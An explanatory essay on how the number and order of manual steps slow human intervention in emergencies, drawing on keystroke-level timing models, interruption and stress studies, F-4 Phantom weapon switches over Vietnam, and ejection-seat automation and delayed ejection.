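# How the number and order of manual steps delays human intervention under time pressure

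## What each step costs when time is short

Before operators can fire a weapon, restart an engine or halt a computer program, they often have to set switches, change modes or confirm dialogs. Each of these steps takes time and can go wrong. Both problems can arise in an airliner's emergency descent. When the cabin loses pressure at cruising altitude, the crew must descend quickly to breathable air. One step is to deploy the speedbrake, panels on the wings that add drag and let the aircraft descend faster. In *Line Pilot Performance of Memory Items*, Au describes an earlier study in which some crews worked from memory and others read from the checklist. The crews with the checklist took longer over the steps but reached a safe altitude sooner, because the crews working from memory occasionally forgot the speedbrake.

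A manual action that has to come before the intended action can take effect is a *configuration step*. Configuration steps make up one part of the *intervention time*:

intervention time = detection + decision + configuration steps + system response

The *available time* runs from the first sign of a threat until acting no longer helps. Intervention succeeds only if it fits within that time. In the descent study, the crews who worked from memory saved a little time on the third term of the sum but lost more on the fourth, because the airplane descended slowly without the speedbrake. The same sum applies to a warship's crew facing an approaching missile, a firm whose trading software has gone wrong, and a person who must stop an AI agent (an AI system that pursues a task by taking a series of actions through software tools).

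Detecting a threat and deciding how to respond can use up the available time before anyone touches a switch. A shorter procedure does not help a crew that has not noticed the threat, and pilots sometimes fail to react to alarms that were loud enough to hear. *P300 Event-Related Potential as an Indicator of Inattentional Deafness?* gives several explanations, including distrust after many false alarms, an urge to silence the noise before working out what it means, and the limited capacity of a busy mind to take in an unexpected sound. Martin, Murray and Bates (2013) drew on pilot interviews, a simulator experiment and accident reports to argue that severe startle can also cause freezing or denial.

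### Estimating the time of a step

Stuart Card, Thomas Moran and Allen Newell published the keystroke-level model in 1980 to predict how long a practised user needs for a routine computer task. The analyst writes down every physical action in order, adds a pause wherever the user has to think or look for something, assigns each item a standard time and adds up the times. Baecker (1997), in *Models of Routine Cognitive Skills in Interactive Computer Usage (e.g., Text Editing)*, writes the sum as

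T = T<sub>K</sub> + T<sub>P</sub> + T<sub>H</sub> + T<sub>D</sub> + T<sub>M</sub> + T<sub>R</sub>

for keystrokes, pointing, moving the hands, drawing, mental preparation and waiting for the system's response. The times below are mostly those in a tutorial by Kieras (1993), *Using the Keystroke-Level Model to Estimate Execution Times*, which adds a separate operator for the mouse button.

| Operator | What the user does | Standard time |
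|---|---|---|
| K | Presses a key | 0.28 s for an average typist (0.12 to 1.2 s by skill) |
| P | Points at a target with the mouse | 1.1 s (typically 0.8 to 1.5 s) |
| B | Presses or releases the mouse button | 0.1 s |
| H | Moves a hand between keyboard and mouse | 0.4 s |
| D | Draws straight lines with the mouse | Depends on their number and length |
| M | Recalls, decides, finds or checks something | 1.2 s (1.35 s in the original model) |
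| R or W | Waits for the system | Depends on the system |

Baecker reports that the model's predictions had a root-mean-square error of 21% in a test on 11 systems and 14 tasks. Simpler versions were less accurate, and one that counted only keystrokes had an error of 49%. The number of buttons on a panel is therefore a poor guide to how long the panel takes to use.

Kieras analyzes how long it takes to delete a file on a Macintosh by dragging its icon to a trash can. The hand movements take 3.5 seconds. An experienced user also pauses twice to think and finishes in 5.9 seconds. A new user pauses seven times to find each target and check each result, and Kieras puts the total at 12.6 seconds, although his operator times add up to 11.9. In a second version of the task, another window covers the trash can and the user has to move it first. This raises the time for hand movements from 3.5 to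 6.3 seconds and adds three pauses for the user to notice the obstruction, choose a free spot on the screen and begin the move. Moving the window is a simple configuration step, and much of the time it adds is spent thinking.

In an emergency, an experienced operator may perform more like a new user than his years of service would suggest. According to Kieras, people merge a series of actions into one fluent unit only when the series never varies and they perform it very often. Operators don't perform emergency procedures that often. Au notes that airline pilots typically study the steps they must memorize only before a proficiency check, every 6 or 12 months. The model also assumes that the user makes no mistakes, and its times come from keyboard and mouse use, so its estimate for a rarely practised procedure on a cockpit panel is more likely a minimum than an accurate prediction.

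The decision term has a regularity of its own. In 1952 the psychologist W. E. Hick related the time people take to choose a response to the number of responses they might have to make. For n equally likely alternatives, a common form of Hick's law is

reaction time = a + b log<sub>2</sub> n

where a covers seeing the signal and moving, and b is the extra time for each doubling of the alternatives. Going from two options to four costs as much as going from four to eight. It follows that one choice among eight labelled buttons takes a + 3b, while three two-way menus in a row, which lead to the same eight outcomes, take 3a + 3b plus the extra movements. On this arithmetic a deep menu is slower than a wide panel, provided that the operator knows the panel and does not have to search it. The law has limits. Practice weakens the effect, as does a natural match between signal and response, and eye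 movements escape it altogether, as Berryhill, Kveraga and colleagues (2005) note in *Effect of uncertainty on the time course for selection of verbal name*.

### How errors accumulate

A hypothetical procedure has eight manual steps that take 1.5 seconds each, or 12 seconds in total. If the threat leaves 20 seconds and the system needs 3 seconds to respond, the operator has 5 seconds to notice the threat and decide what to do.

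Now suppose that the operator gets any single step wrong with probability p, and that the steps are independent of one another. The chance of getting all n steps right is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, so the chance of at least one error is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

With eight steps, that comes to about 8% of attempts when p = 1% and about 34% when p = 5%.

Some of these errors are *slips*, in which the operator does something other than what they meant to do, such as pressing the key next to the right one. Others are *mode errors*, in which the action would be right in one system setting but is wrong in the active one, such as typing a password correctly with Caps Lock on. Procedures that consist largely of setting modes are prone to slips that cause mode errors. For example, a slip at the second step leaves the system in the wrong mode, and the correct button press at the eighth step then has the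 wrong effect.

That combination is one reason real steps are not independent. Fatigue, haste or a misunderstanding can also spoil several steps in the same attempt. If errors always occurred together, the chance of at least one in the example would stay at 5%; if no attempt ever contained more than one, it would be 40%. The formula's 34% lies between these limits. When errors cluster, fewer attempts go wrong than the formula predicts, but those that do go wrong are worse than it implies.

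The worst clusters start with a wrong diagnosis, after which a pilot can carry out every step accurately and still not address the fault. Au sat 16 Boeing 737 pilots, one at a time, in front of a poster of the flight deck, described five failures and asked them to respond as they would in flight. He excluded one pilot who had guessed the study's purpose. Only two of the other 15 reached the correct checklist for a surging engine, one of them after Au had let slip the word "surging". Across the five failures, he counted 23 wrong checklist choices and attributed 20 of them to fixation on a single cue.

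People also catch errors, which the formula ignores. When Au described an engine start with no oil pressure, four pilots opened the wrong checklist, and two of them realised because its steps made no sense for an aircraft on the ground. Correcting an error still takes time. In the invented procedure, an operator who goes back to repeat two steps uses 3 of the 5 seconds left for noticing and deciding. Au's sample was small and his pilots were sitting safely at a table, so his counts do not give an error rate for real emergencies, but they do cast doubt on danger being the only cause of such errors.

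### Stress and interruption

Nuclear safety analysts use standard values of p and multiply them for stress, but experiments show more directly what makes errors more frequent. In *Pilot Performance in Instrument-Based Tasks Under Acute Stress*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) exposed some of their 91 student pilots to loud noise, which raised heart rate and anxiety. Forty-two of the students then had to recover the aircraft's attitude from an instrument. With one display format, the stressed group responded in 468 milliseconds, against 491 for the control group, but its error rate was 1.35%, five times the control group's 0.27%. If each of eight steps had these error rates, the formula would put the chance of at least one error at about 2% without stress and 10% with it, while stress would save about a fifth of a second in total.

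That is an extrapolation from single responses. In the other display format, Jiang and colleagues found no significant difference in speed or accuracy, and on the simplest of their landing tasks stress made the students faster without making them less accurate. They concluded that stress harms performance on complex tasks. Loud noise is also a mild substitute for danger. Au, summarising a review by the psychologist Alan Baddeley, reports that studies of divers, soldiers and combat aviators found that danger narrows attention or slows work with the hands. Narrowed attention can help with the task a person considers important, but it harms performance on whatever seems peripheral. A preparatory switch can easily seem peripheral to someone watching the threat.

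Emergencies also interrupt people with alarms, radio calls and questions from colleagues. Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014), in *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, tested 300 students on a repeating sequence of seven steps whose order spelled UNRAVEL. At each step the student judged one feature of a letter and a digit on the screen, such as whether a character was underlined or italic, or whether the letter came near the start of the alphabet. Each step had its own pair of response keys, so the experimenters could tell which step the student believed came next. About every six steps, the task interrupted the student, who had to type a few characters into a box.

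Students who were interrupted to type four characters, which took 4.4 seconds on average, performed the wrong step 5.8% of the time on the first step afterwards, against 1.8% on later steps. Typing two characters took only 2.8 seconds but still raised the rate from 2.0% to 4.3%. The interruptions disrupted students' memory of their place in the sequence but did not make their judgements worse. The formula uses the four-character rates to give about a 12% chance of a sequence error in seven uninterrupted steps. The chance rises to about 16% if one interruption falls among them.

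The participants were students with nothing at stake, and the display gave them no clue to their place in the sequence. Switches that stay visibly up or down give such a clue, as does a finger on a paper checklist. The size of the effect will therefore differ between control panels, but the result clearly shows that a three-second distraction is long enough to matter.

The timing of an interruption also affects how likely people are to make mistakes. In *Distraction and action slips in an everyday task*, Botvinick and Bylsma (2005) had people make coffee and found that distractions toward the middle of a sequence of actions led to more slips than distractions near its end. People are also prone to forget a last step left after they have achieved their main goal, such as taking the original out of a photocopier. Li (2008) studied how the timing of an interruption affects this kind of omission.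 A designer who can choose the order of steps has reason to keep the essential ones away from the end of the procedure.

Short pauses between steps can help people carry out a procedure. In *Brief Lags in Interrupted Sequential Performance*, Altmann and Trafton (2015) gave 150 participants the same seven-step task and blanked the screen for one second after about half of the steps, chosen at random. Participants kept their place better after these pauses. Altmann and Trafton's explanation is that a person finds the next step by first recalling the last one performed, and a short pause makes that memory stand out from older ones. People lose this benefit when they work through a procedure as fast as they can.

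Earlier experiments have produced mixed results on whether people get used to interruptions. Radović, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Opposite effects of interruption frequency on performance in interrupted and uninterrupted multistep*, varied how often they interrupted a five-step task. Groups interrupted 75% of the time resumed faster and more accurately than the group interrupted least, but the most frequently interrupted group worked more slowly when it was not interrupted. They attribute this to the time-consuming precautions people take when they expect to lose their place. An operator whose shifts are usually quiet would have little reason to take such precautions.

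### Presetting, batching and automation

There are several ways to get configuration steps out of the available time, and they fail differently.

*Presetting* means doing steps before a threat appears. If the operator in the invented example presets six of the eight steps, 3 seconds of work remain instead of 12, and at p = 5% the chance of an error under pressure drops from 34% to about 10%. The operator can still make errors in the six early steps, but has time to check them. However, someone has to guess the threat in advance. Settings chosen for a different threat can cause a mode error, and equipment left ready to act is easier to set off by accident.

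*Batching* lets one operator action carry out or approve several steps together. All eight steps then take 1.5 seconds and offer one opportunity for a slip, but that slip sets everything wrong at once. Grouping does not always save time. Kieras considered adding a Delete command to the Macintosh's menus. When the trash can was hidden, the command cut the physical time from 6.3 to 4.8 seconds, and a keyboard shortcut cut it to 2.66. When the trash can was visible, the menu took 4.8 seconds and dragging took 3.5, because the menu required an extra mouse movement.

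With *automation*, the system carries out the steps itself. If a person still has to start the sequence, the total delay still includes the time for detection and decision, and a crew that misses the alarm is no better off than before. If the system also starts the action, detection and decision no longer depend on a person, and the outcome depends on the sensors and on rules written in advance. The two arrangements differ enough that we can infer little about one from evidence for the other.

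Not every step is waste. A *confirmation step*, such as a dialog that asks whether the user really means to delete a file, exists only to prevent an unintended or wrong action. Let q be the chance that a command is wrong, r the share of wrong commands that the confirmation catches, and d the added chance that the delay makes a correct command come too late. Roughly, the step is worth having when

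q × r × (harm of a wrong action) > d × (harm of acting too late)

For deleting files, d is practically zero and the delay from the dialog doesn't matter. In the invented emergency, the same dialog takes about 2.5 seconds on the keystroke-level times (1.2 to check, 1.1 to point, 0.2 to click), which is half the time the operator had left for noticing and deciding. The value of r can also change. Kieras observes that experienced users skip the checking and sometimes make errors as a result. If an operator clicks through the dialog out of habit, it prevents no errors but still takes 1.3 seconds.

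## Weapon switches in fighter cockpits over Vietnam

The F-4 Phantom was the main American fighter in the air battles over North Vietnam, which were fought, with long interruptions, from 1965 to early 1973. The U.S. Navy had wanted an aircraft that could shoot down Soviet nuclear bombers with missiles far from its ships, if possible before the F-4's crew could see them. Over Vietnam, F-4 crews fought close, turning battles with MiGs, the small, agile Soviet-built fighters of the North Vietnamese air force. *The Shootdown of Trigger 4* (Harmer and Anderegg, 2001) explains that pilots would do almost anything to get the first shot, because it put the opponent on the defensive.

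In *Sierra Hotel*, Anderegg (2001) calls the layout of the cockpit switches a nightmare and claims that American crews missed many victories because of it. The book is an official Air Force history, but Anderegg is also a witness who flew 170 combat missions in the F-4. He relied heavily on interviews with other airmen about 30 years after the events.

### The missile panel

The F-4 carried four Sparrow missiles and four Sidewinders, and the crew had to prepare each type differently. For a Sparrow, the man in the back seat found the target on the radar and locked onto it. The pilot selected the Sparrow and pulled the trigger on the control stick. The missile followed the radar energy that bounced off the target and would lose the target if the radar did, so the pilot had to keep his aircraft pointed roughly at the MiG until the missile hit.

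The Sidewinder steered itself toward the heat of a jet exhaust. It hissed in the pilot's headset when he selected it and growled when he pointed the aircraft at a heat source. Once he heard the growl, he could fire and turn away.

Four small switches on a panel in front of the pilot's left knee controlled the Sparrow and Sidewinder missiles. The third switch from the left set which type the trigger would fire. The up position selected a Sparrow, and the middle position selected a Sidewinder. Each push to the bottom position moved the system to the next Sidewinder.

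The pilot could judge the switch's position by ear. If he heard the hiss, he had a Sidewinder selected. If he heard nothing, he might have a Sparrow selected, have run out of Sidewinders, or have set the volume too low to hear the hiss in combat. A Sidewinder with a bad tone could also mislead him. According to Anderegg, he could be sure only if he looked down, found the switch and checked it, and he had to do this while trying to keep track of a small aircraft that was turning hard.

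This design makes mode errors more likely. Suppose a pilot behind a MiG thought he had selected a Sidewinder, but the switch was still set to Sparrow. He could line up correctly, pull the trigger at the right moment and still release a missile with no radar lock to follow.

Anderegg does not say how long the pilot took to find and move the switch. Based on keystroke-level times for office computers, finding it, moving a hand to it and pressing it would take about 1.9 seconds. Two fighters approaching head-on, each flying at 500 knots, close the distance by a mile every three seconds, so they would come about 0.6 miles closer in 1.9 seconds. The estimate is crude, and it leaves out the time the pilot needed to find the MiG again when he looked up. That may well have been the longer delay, since thick window frames restricted the view forward and neither man could see much behind the wings.

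### Setting the switches before the fight

Some pilots asked their ground crew for a piece of the stiff plastic tubing that mechanics used to take oil samples. They cut off a two-inch length and pushed it over the missile selector, so it stuck out well beyond the other switches.

After takeoff, the pilot also listened to each Sidewinder to compare their tones. He stepped through them until he had selected the worst one, then moved the switch up to Sparrow so that he was ready to fire one. If he suddenly needed a Sidewinder, he could swat the tubing down with his left hand. This moved the switch to the bottom position, skipped the worst missile and put it last in the firing order.

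The pilot thus did the slow work of comparing missiles during a quiet part of the flight and combined two later steps into one movement that he could make without looking. He still had to guess which type of missile he would need first, but the tubing let him correct a wrong guess quickly, at least in one direction.

Crews also preset their switches through a formal routine called the fence check. *The Vietnam Air War* (Ridnouer, 2016), a collection of first-person accounts by American airmen, defines it as a checklist that crews ran before entering a threat area. They moved cockpit switches from "safe" to "arm" settings so they could fight immediately with as few switch movements as possible. They also turned off the exterior lights and minimized emissions from their sensors.

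Although arming their weapons on the runway would have saved them the checklist, crews kept the safe settings over friendly territory, presumably because an accidental launch there could only do harm. They went through the steps at the fence check, when the risk of being unready began to outweigh the risk of an accident. They still could not make choices in advance that depended on the fight itself, for example on whether the MiG would be five miles ahead or half a mile to the left.

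In 1967 the Air Force introduced the F-4D, a version of the F-4 wired for the AIM-4D Falcon instead of the Sidewinder. Like the Sidewinder, the Falcon homed on heat, and its sensor needed cooling to work well. Angevine (2020), in *Adapting to Disruption*, explains that the Falcon carried its small supply of coolant inside the missile body. Once the pilot armed the missile, he had two minutes to fire it before it stopped working.

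That limit defeated the purpose of a fence check. A fighter at 500 knots covers about 17 nautical miles in two minutes, so a pilot who armed his Falcons at the edge of hostile airspace would probably have useless missiles by the time he met a MiG. If he waited until he saw one, he had an extra step to perform when he had little time. The Navy avoided this problem with its own cooled missile, the AIM-9D Sidewinder, by putting the coolant bottle in the launch rail, with enough coolant for a long engagement.

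The Falcon performed poorly in combat. Less than three months after it arrived, the Air Force's Pacific headquarters decided to replace it with the older AIM-9B Sidewinder, and technicians had to rewire the F-4Ds to carry the Sidewinder. Angevine does not say how many shots crews lost because the coolant had run out, so it is unclear how much the arming limit contributed to the Falcon's poor performance.

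### From bombing to air combat

American fighters over North Vietnam often carried bombs, and their pilots might have to fight a MiG on the way to the target. The F-4 and the F-105 Thunderchief, a fast single-seat aircraft designed to deliver nuclear weapons at low altitude, did much of this bombing. Both had bombing computers, but these were so unreliable that most pilots aimed by hand.

To switch from bombing to air combat, an F-4 pilot had to reset his gunsight and other systems. The gunsight projected a dot that he placed over his target. Because a bomb falls as it flies forward, he lowered the dot by 120 milliradians for a typical practice dive. A milliradian covers one foot at a distance of 1,000 feet. If he then met a MiG 1,000 feet ahead and put the lowered dot on it, the nose of his aircraft would be pointing about 120 feet too high.

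Anderegg focuses on the F-4 and does not list the steps that an F-105 pilot needed for the same change. When President Johnson stopped the bombing of North Vietnam in November 1968, only two Air Force pilots had been credited with two victories each, and one of them, Captain Max Brestel, had scored both while flying alone in an F-105. Futrell, Greenhalgh and colleagues (1976), in *Aces and Aerial Victories*, note that the Air Force then divided credit between the two men in an F-4, which lowered F-4 pilots' scores. Brestel's record shows that one man could manage the F-105 in a fight, but it is little evidence of how often other pilots failed because of the switches.

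The Air Force eventually redesigned the controls of its newest F-4, the F-4E, in a package of changes numbered 556. It added a weapon selector to the outside of the left throttle, where the pilot kept his left hand for most of a fight, so he no longer had to look down or feel around a panel to change weapons. Pilots called it the pinkie switch because they moved it with the little finger. Forward selected the Sparrow, the middle position the Sidewinder, and aft the gun.

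A second new switch, on the front of the same throttle, changed the radar, the gunsight and other systems from bombing to air combat with one push. Batching these changes loses very little flexibility, because a pilot who meets a MiG is unlikely to want his radar set for one task and his sight for the other. Hugh Moreland, who came to the modified F-4E from another fighter, told Anderegg that he needed only a few hours in the aircraft to see the switch's value. The modification also grouped the bombing switches on a single panel and gave the crew more ways to space their bombs.

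### Hands on throttle and stick

The designers of the F-15, which entered service in 1974, took the idea further. They put every switch the pilot needed in a dogfight on the throttles or the control stick, an arrangement known as hands-on-throttle-and-stick. They sorted the other controls by when the pilot would use them. Controls he could set on the ground and seldom had to change went on the right, beside the hand that flew the aircraft. Those he might have to change in the air went on the left or just below the gunsight. In the F-4, by contrast, the pilot had to let go of the stick, or fly with his left hand, to adjust the transponder that identified him to air traffic controllers.

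The F-15 carried only one person, so the pilot also did the work of the F-4's back-seater. He rolled a small wheel with his left little finger to aim the radar up or down, and used a button under his left middle finger to move a marker over the target. Pressing the same button locked the radar onto it.

In a close fight, the pilot could leave more of this to the computer. When he pulled the weapon selector back to the gun position, the radar, unless it was already following a target, scanned the air ahead out to ten miles and automatically locked onto the first thing it found. That one movement chose the weapon, changed the radar's mode and started the search. The pilot still decided whether to fire. The automatic lock saved time, but the first aircraft the radar found might not be the one he wanted, or might be friendly.

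The new controls took practice. Pilots called working all the switches at once "playing the piccolo" and joked that they needed lessons. Pilots can use a switch under a finger quickly only if they remember which finger to use and which direction to move it, and some of the buttons had several functions. Anderegg, who flew the F-15 for more than ten years, thought the faster access was well worth the practice. He reports that combat veterans particularly enjoyed the radar because they and their friends had missed MiGs in a badly designed cockpit.

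The switches were probably not the only reason for their enthusiasm. The F-15 also had stronger engines, a much better view from the cockpit and a radar that could pick out aircraft flying low over the ground. A glass display in front of the pilot drew a green box around the target and showed when it was within range of the selected missile.

### How many victories did the switches cost?

Anderegg says pilots missed "many" MiG kills because some set the switches wrongly and others had no chance to set them, but he gives no number. Angevine calls the missile controls a "nightmare" but attributes the word to one F-4 pilot. That pilot is probably Anderegg, who flew the F-4 and uses the same word, so Angevine's description is probably not separate evidence.

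During the first bombing campaign, from 1965 to 1968, crews fired about 330 Sparrow missiles for about 27 kills, a success rate of just over 8%. The rate for the AIM-9B Sidewinder was about 15%. Based on operational tests before the war, the services had expected 71% of Sparrows and 65% of Sidewinders to hit.

Most of that shortfall cannot be due to slow switches. By the time a crew fired a Sparrow, the pilot had already selected it and pulled the trigger. The switch could spoil such a shot only if he had selected the wrong missile or reached the right setting too late for a good shot. A pilot who was still looking for the switch when the MiG escaped never fired, so his lost chance does not appear in these figures. The firing totals show that the missiles had serious problems of their own, but they don't show whether Anderegg's "many" means five or fifty.

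Neither type of missile suited a target that turned hard, and both worked badly at low altitude. A Sparrow fired from two miles behind a MiG could take 20 seconds to reach it, and in that time the radar might lose the MiG among reflections from the ground. Some Sparrows never left the aircraft, and others fell away without their motors lighting. According to Angevine, nearly all the tests before the war had used high-flying drones that did not maneuver, and the testers blamed failures on poor maintenance or badly run tests.

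Pilots also fired from ranges or angles at which the missile had no chance of hitting. Anderegg calls this perhaps the biggest problem in air combat over Vietnam, which is hard to reconcile with his emphasis on the switches elsewhere. In the late 1970s, a test squadron fitted a few F-4s with lights that flashed in front of the pilot when the target came within range. The idea was sound, but the aircraft's computer was too slow for it.

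#### Rules and surprise

For most of the war, the rules of engagement required F-4 crews to identify a MiG by sight before they fired. In a head-on approach, the Sparrow missile could reach a target more than ten miles away but needed nearly three miles to arm and steer. At a closing speed of a mile every three seconds, a crew that could fire on radar alone had about 21 seconds to do so. A crew that had to see the MiG first could not take the shot, even with two seconds saved at the missile panel, because a pilot could not recognize so small an aircraft until it was too close for the missile.

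Futrell and colleagues also attribute the low number of victories partly to North Vietnamese pilots avoiding fights when they were at a disadvantage, and partly to a period of more than three years with hardly any American flying over the North. Their book is an official collection of combat reports, and its preface focuses more on explaining the scores than on criticizing the aircraft. The lack of any mention of switches in the preface is therefore only weak evidence that they didn't matter.

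A Pentagon research office requested the largest investigation of the air battles, called Red Baron, in 1966. The Weapons Systems Evaluation Group's *Air-to-Air Encounters in Southeast Asia* (1967) was the first of its four volumes. The group's 1968 report of the same title covered the F-105's encounters before March 1967. Angevine reports that the study traced many Air Force losses to MiG-21s that attacked from behind, almost unseen. It also found that gaining a position of advantage first was the most important factor in deciding a fight.

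*Findings in the Project Red Baron Report*, a short summary in the Air Force training publication Torch, reports that crews had too many kinds of mission to master air combat, that those who were shot down rarely saw their attacker, and that few had ever practised against anything like a MiG. It does not list switches, but a summary this short would leave out many smaller findings. Unseen attacks also explain American losses to MiGs better than they explain how MiGs escaped, though faster switches could not have saved a crew that never saw its attacker.

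#### Training

Air Force pilots had little practice in air combat. In the standard six months of training between 1954 and 1962, they flew more than 100 missions against ground targets and six against other aircraft. During the war, some F-4 training classes skipped air combat altogether, because commanders thought it too dangerous. In 1965 the average fighter pilot over North Vietnam had more than 500 hours in his type of aircraft. By 1968, after the Air Force had decided that nobody should serve a second tour until everyone had served one, the average was below 250.

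Inexperience probably worsened the delay caused by the switches. A pilot who has used a panel for years may find the third switch from the left by touch, while a newcomer from transport aircraft has to think about it. If so, inadequate training also contributed to some of the lost victories that Anderegg blames on the cockpit, and better training would have recovered some of them without changing the aircraft.

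The Navy tried roughly that at the school known as Top Gun, which it opened in 1968. By mid-1972, more than 200 of its aviators had practised there against aircraft that resembled MiGs. The instructors taught them to rely mainly on the Sidewinder because it was more dependable than the Sparrow. As a side effect, pilots had less reason to switch missiles mid-fight. The Air Force focused mostly on better equipment during those years.

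*The Phantom Menace* (Hankins, 2013) compares how the Navy and the Air Force fared. By 1968, F-4s and MiGs were shooting each other down at a ratio of nearly one to one. When heavy bombing resumed in 1972, the Navy's training proved effective, while the Air Force's ratio got worse despite its new technology. In the last three months, a ground-based warning system improved results even more than Top Gun had. Neither improvement depended on new cockpit switches. The comparison is imperfect because the Navy also flew in pairs while the Air Force flew in groups of four, and the two services used different versions of the missiles. Still, the results suggest that skill and early warning helped more than equipment, at least the equipment that arrived in time.

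#### The aircraft that arrived too late

The 556 modification arrived too late. The Air Force brought it to Vietnam through a program called Rivet Haste, which trained experienced combat crews in Nevada in the late summer and fall of 1972. Each crew flew three practice missions against MiGs that the Air Force had secretly obtained. Their F-4Es had the new switches, a new wing that made the aircraft much safer at low speed, and a telescope in the wing that could show a MiG on a cockpit screen while it was still far enough away to shoot.

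The crews flew a handful of missions, and the last bombing halt of the war began less than two weeks after they arrived. They never shot down a MiG, but with so few flights that isn't evidence against the new switches. Even if they had shot down a dozen, nobody could have told whether the pinkie switch, the wing, the telescope or the crews themselves were responsible.

Separating these causes would have required a trial in which the same pilots fought with both the old panel and the new one, using the same aircraft and missiles, while someone recorded how long they took and how often they chose the wrong weapon. None of the trials Anderegg describes did this. By 1977 the Air Force and Navy could record mock battles in detail on a range in Nevada, where they flew F-15s and F-14s for months against small fighters that played the enemy. They used the range to compare competing designs for the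 next heat-seeking missile.

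## Ejection seats and automatic ground-collision avoidance

An ejection seat throws a pilot clear of an aircraft that the pilot can no longer save. In the 1940s, pilots had to complete several steps to eject, while on most modern seats they only pull a handle. Some pilots still die because they pull it too late, so delay remains a problem even with fewer steps. The F-16 fighter now also has a system that automatically steers the aircraft away from the ground just before it would crash.

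### From five actions to one pull

Before ejection seats, a pilot had to open the canopy, unbuckle his straps, climb out, jump clear and open his parachute by hand. This became too dangerous as aircraft got faster. In June 1947 the British authorities chose a seat made by Martin-Baker for all their new jets. An explosive charge shot the seat and pilot out of the cockpit. According to the Royal Aeronautical Society's *History of ejection seats*, the pilot still had to undo his harness, get away from the seat and pull the ripcord after that.

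He had five things to do, including releasing the canopy and firing the seat. The Federation of American Scientists describes a later American seat that did most of them automatically.

| Step | Early Martin-Baker seat | Later American seat |
|---|---|---|
| Release the canopy | Pilot releases it | Pilot squeezes a trigger |
| Fire the seat | Pilot pulls a screen down over his face | Automatic, 0.33 s after the trigger |
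| Undo the harness | Pilot undoes it | Automatic, after a delay of 1 s |
| Get clear of the seat | Pilot pushes himself away | Automatic separator |
| Open the parachute | Pilot pulls the ripcord | A lanyard on the belt starts the opening |

On the American seat, the pilot had to raise two handgrips fully before he could reach the triggers. That extra movement made an accidental ejection less likely and added little time, because it left his hands at the triggers.

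A rough calculation shows how much height the pilot could lose during the last three steps. Suppose that each step takes 1.5 seconds by hand, that the aircraft is sinking at 200 feet per second, and that the charge throws the seat upward at 60 feet per second, slightly more than early seats achieved. Ignoring air resistance, the pilot falls about 950 feet in the 4.5 seconds he needs to pull the ripcord. If the belt opens automatically after one second, he has fallen about 160 feet by then. The manual figure applies only to a pilot who is conscious, uninjured and not tumbling, while an automatic belt also works for pilots who don't meet those conditions.

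The handle's position also caused delay. A pilot needed time to find the screen handle above his head and pull it out fully, and in a hard turn he could not raise his arms to reach it. Designers therefore added a second handle at the front of the seat. In the F-4 Phantom, one pull on either handle released the canopy and fired the seat, and the rest of the sequence, through the opening of the parachute, was automatic.

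Current seats also vary the ejection sequence. Air & Space's *How Things Work* explains that sensors measure the conditions and a processor selects one of three modes, or up to five on some Navy seats. Opening the main parachute immediately at 50,000 feet would leave the pilot hanging in air with little oxygen, so the automation releases a small parachute to steady him and delays the main one until he has fallen to about 15,000 feet.

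The manual steps remain as a backup. *Separation Of Parachute From Crewmembers*, a U.S. Navy training text, instructs the occupant of one type of seat to lean forward, push the seat away with his hands and pull the ripcord if the automatic separation fails. These steps help only if he has enough height left to notice the failure and respond. In 2020 an F-16 pilot died after the electronic sequencer in his seat failed. The Air Force already knew of a problem with the part and was replacing it on its normal maintenance schedule.

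### What the survival figures show

The available figures allow only a rough comparison of survival before and after automation, because they are not matched for altitude and speed. Miles (2015), in *Factors Associated with Delayed Ejection in Mishaps Between 1993 and 2013*, cites a review of U.S. Air Force escapes from 1962 to 1966. Of 835 ejections, 135 were fatal, so about 84% of crew members survived. In about 80 of the deaths (59%), the parachute did not have time to slow the fall. For later years, Miles cites survival rates above 80%.

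These survival rates do not show that decades of better seats changed almost nothing. The later rates come from studies of Australian and Finnish pilots, and the Australian one goes back to 1951. Many American seats already opened the belt automatically by the early 1960s, so the 84% does not describe the manual sequence either. The rates also leave out everyone who died without ejecting. A better seat may lead pilots to eject when they would once have died in the cockpit. If some of them still die, the survival rate among those who eject can fall even though more pilots live.

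Altitude matters, though the data are limited. Miles cites a 1967 study in which 65% to 70% of low-altitude ejections from U.S. Navy aircraft succeeded, over land and water. The Air Force's success rate at all altitudes was well above that, at 84%, but the two services flew different aircraft.

Ejection seats gained rockets while engineers were still automating the ejection sequence. A seat on a parked aircraft needs the most thrust, because it has to lift the pilot high enough for a parachute to open. HistoryNet reports that in 1961 a rocket seat fired a test subject named Doddy Hay from the ground to a height of 300 feet. By the same rough arithmetic as before, a seat that leaves the ground at 60 feet per second is back down in under four seconds, while one that reaches 300 feet stays up for more than eight. Survival rates therefore combine the effect of the rocket, which lengthened the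 available time, with that of the automatic belt and parachute, which shortened the intervention time. In 1965 an American seat introduced a third change, a parachute pulled open by a small gun.

Miles notes that American bombers also moved from low-level attacks to higher altitudes around 1995, which gave their crews more time to eject. However, aviators who eject in combat are much more likely to be badly hurt than those who eject in peacetime. Because these factors also affect outcomes, no survival table shows how many lives were saved by automating each step. The case for automation therefore rests mainly on how long the manual steps take, since a pilot near the ground does not have several seconds to spare.

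### Ejecting too late

A fast ejection seat does not help if the crew member fires it too late or not at all. Miles recounts that in 1957 a researcher named Zeller found that more than a third of the airmen who died had been above 2,000 feet when the emergency began and should have been able to eject successfully. *Survive!* (1999), an issue of the U.S. Air Force's flying safety magazine, attributes more unsuccessful ejections to delay than to any other cause. *Aeromedical Aspects of Emergency Egress (NACES)*, a Navy training text, lists failure to eject as the leading cause of death in tactical jets.

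Miles measured the delay more systematically, using Air Force reports on every ejection-seat aircraft lost in flight between 1993 and 2013. He classified 366 crew members by the height at which they ejected. The recommended minimum was 2,000 feet above the ground if the aircraft was under control and 10,000 feet if it was not. He made allowances for emergencies that began below those heights and for pilots who lost control on the way down. He counted anyone who should have ejected but never did as delayed.

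By this measure 201 of the 366, or 55%, were late. That does not mean that 201 people hesitated. The share depended heavily on what had gone wrong:

| Cause of the emergency | Crew members | Late or never ejected |
|---|---|---|
| Collision with an aircraft or wildlife | 71 | 29.6% |
| Mechanical failure | 166 | 44.6% |
| Human factors | 129 | 82.2% |

The "human factors" group included pilots who had passed out in a hard turn and pilots who had lost their sense of which way was up and did not know they were in danger. These pilots failed at the detection stage, and they account for some of the group's 106 late cases. The group also included other crew errors. Excluding the whole group, 95 of 237 people (40%) were late. Most of them presumably knew that something was wrong with the aircraft, and they only had to pull a handle to leave.

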